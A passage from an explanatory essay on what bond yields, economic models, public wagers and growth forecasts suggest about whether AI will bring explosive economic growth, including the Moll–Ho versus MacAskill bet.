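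The result also depends on which releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduces the decline but finds that yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With open and closed models combined, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Investors seem to react to AI, but bond prices don't show whether they expect faster growth.

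The formula may be too simple. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". The formula assumes an extra dollar is worth much less to richer people. But if growth mostly brought new goods, such as treatments that slow ageing, an extra dollar in 2040 might buy something that no amount of money can buy today. People would then have a strong reason to save, and interest rates might rise only a little.

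Other reasons for saving could raise rates much more than the formula suggests. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy where AI replaces all workers and people receive the income from AI labour in proportion to their wealth when AI arrives. People therefore compete to build up wealth before then, and they lend money only at rates high enough to compensate them for not buying capital instead. With arrival dates based on Cotra's and Metaculus' forecasts and productivity growth of 30 percent afterwards, one-year real rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent before AI arrives. Without this competition, they stay near 3 percent, because AI is unlikely to arrive within any given year.

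Real rates are nowhere near 10 percent, so most people with savings probably either don't expect such a future or don't act on it. Maresca notes that many households may pay little attention to AI and assume that economic conditions will stay the same. Professional investors could profit from that mistake by borrowing at low long-term rates, but they might have to wait many years for rates to rise, and few can afford to lose money for that long.

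Companies' spending suggests more optimism. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study in which Wachter and Wachter infer from American technology companies' large AI investments that expected GDP growth is high, though very uncertain. These companies' managers may know more about AI than bond investors do, but they may also be investing because they fear losing to a rival.

### Bets on explosive growth

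A bet requires both sides to define the event precisely, and the side that is wrong loses money. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet by Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US growth will stay below 15 percent through the end of 2033. They stand to lose $240,000 if it doesn't, and William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen stand to lose $60,000 if it does.

| Expects fast growth | Stake | Doubts it | Stake |
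|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above its highest level as of a year earlier. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, recovery from a recession doesn't count. Under the terms, only humans count as people, in case official statistics ever add AI systems to the population. The bet ends as soon as BEA reports a qualifying quarter, and payments rise with consumer prices.

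At odds of four to one, someone who cares only about the expected amount of money should take MacAskill's side if they think the chance of fast growth is above 20 percent. But money may be worth less to them if they win, because the world would be much richer. If they expect to be twice as rich when they collect, and γ is 1 as in the interest-rate example, each dollar they win is worth half as much to them, so they would need to think the chance is at least 33 percent. They might accept a lower chance if they value the publicity. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

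The bet is a much better test of an early explosion than of a later one. Suppose someone gives explosive growth a 50 percent chance this century, including a 10 percent chance by the end of 2033. If it hasn't happened by then, they should lower their estimate for the century from 50 to 44 percent. A win for MacAskill's side would be far more informative, though it would show only one very fast year in one country. Growth could slow soon afterwards, as it did in the American war economy.

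Longer bets cover more of the possible dates. Matthew Barnett has bet Ted Sanders that real gross world product will exceed 130 percent of its previous yearly peak by 1 January 2043, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett would also win if world energy consumption passed the same threshold. Bryan Caplan, the economist who writes the blog, wanted to bet against Barnett on the same theme, though he said he hoped to lose.

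The energy condition partly answers Korinek's question about what is growing. If AI systems multiplied while people's measured consumption stayed flat, GDP might not reflect the change, but power stations would still have to supply the electricity. Energy figures also don't depend on how statisticians adjust prices for quality. But an economy that used energy more efficiently could grow by 30 percent without meeting this condition, so the bet includes both measures.

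### What the next few years can show

Elon Musk guessed in September 2026 that AI would raise US growth from 2 percent to 4 percent in 2027, "maybe even more", The Tribune reports. The economists Bloomberg surveyed in August expected growth of 2 to 2.2 percent through the end of 2027. In September, the Federal Reserve forecast 2.3 percent for 2026, according to MFD.ru.

Growth of 4 percent would support Musk's view that AI is raising growth, but wouldn't prove it. Suppose forecasts for the following year typically miss by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Growth of at least 4 percent would then have a 50 percent chance if Musk's central guess is right and about a 12 percent chance if the economists' is. Someone who initially gave Musk's view a 20 percent chance should raise that to about 52 percent if growth reached 4 percent, and lower it to about 12 percent if it didn't.

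Neither result would change the case for 20 percent growth much. A year of 4 percent growth would fit both Musk's view and the 4 to 5 percent baseline of Moll and Imas, and it could come mostly from construction. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) reports that Michael Pearce, chief US economist at Oxford Economics, expects stronger growth in 2027 than most forecasters do. He also expects growth to depend increasingly on investment in AI and defence and on firms building up inventories.

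Slow growth in 2027 would also prove little about the 2030s, because the gradual path that passes 20 percent in its sixth year starts at only 3 percent. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which of their scenarios the economy is following, though other shocks could hide the early signs. The inflation, war and interest-rate rises of 2026 are shocks of this kind.

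Forecasts of technology-driven growth can be proved wrong quickly when they include a number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil once argued that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, and would reach that rate in less than a year. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* interprets this as a forecast that growth would stay at or above 3.5 percent from about 2002, and compares it with American growth up to 2024. Growth fell well short of that rate, even though computers improved enormously. This is some evidence against assuming that better computing will show up promptly in GDP, but weak evidence about the effects of full automation.
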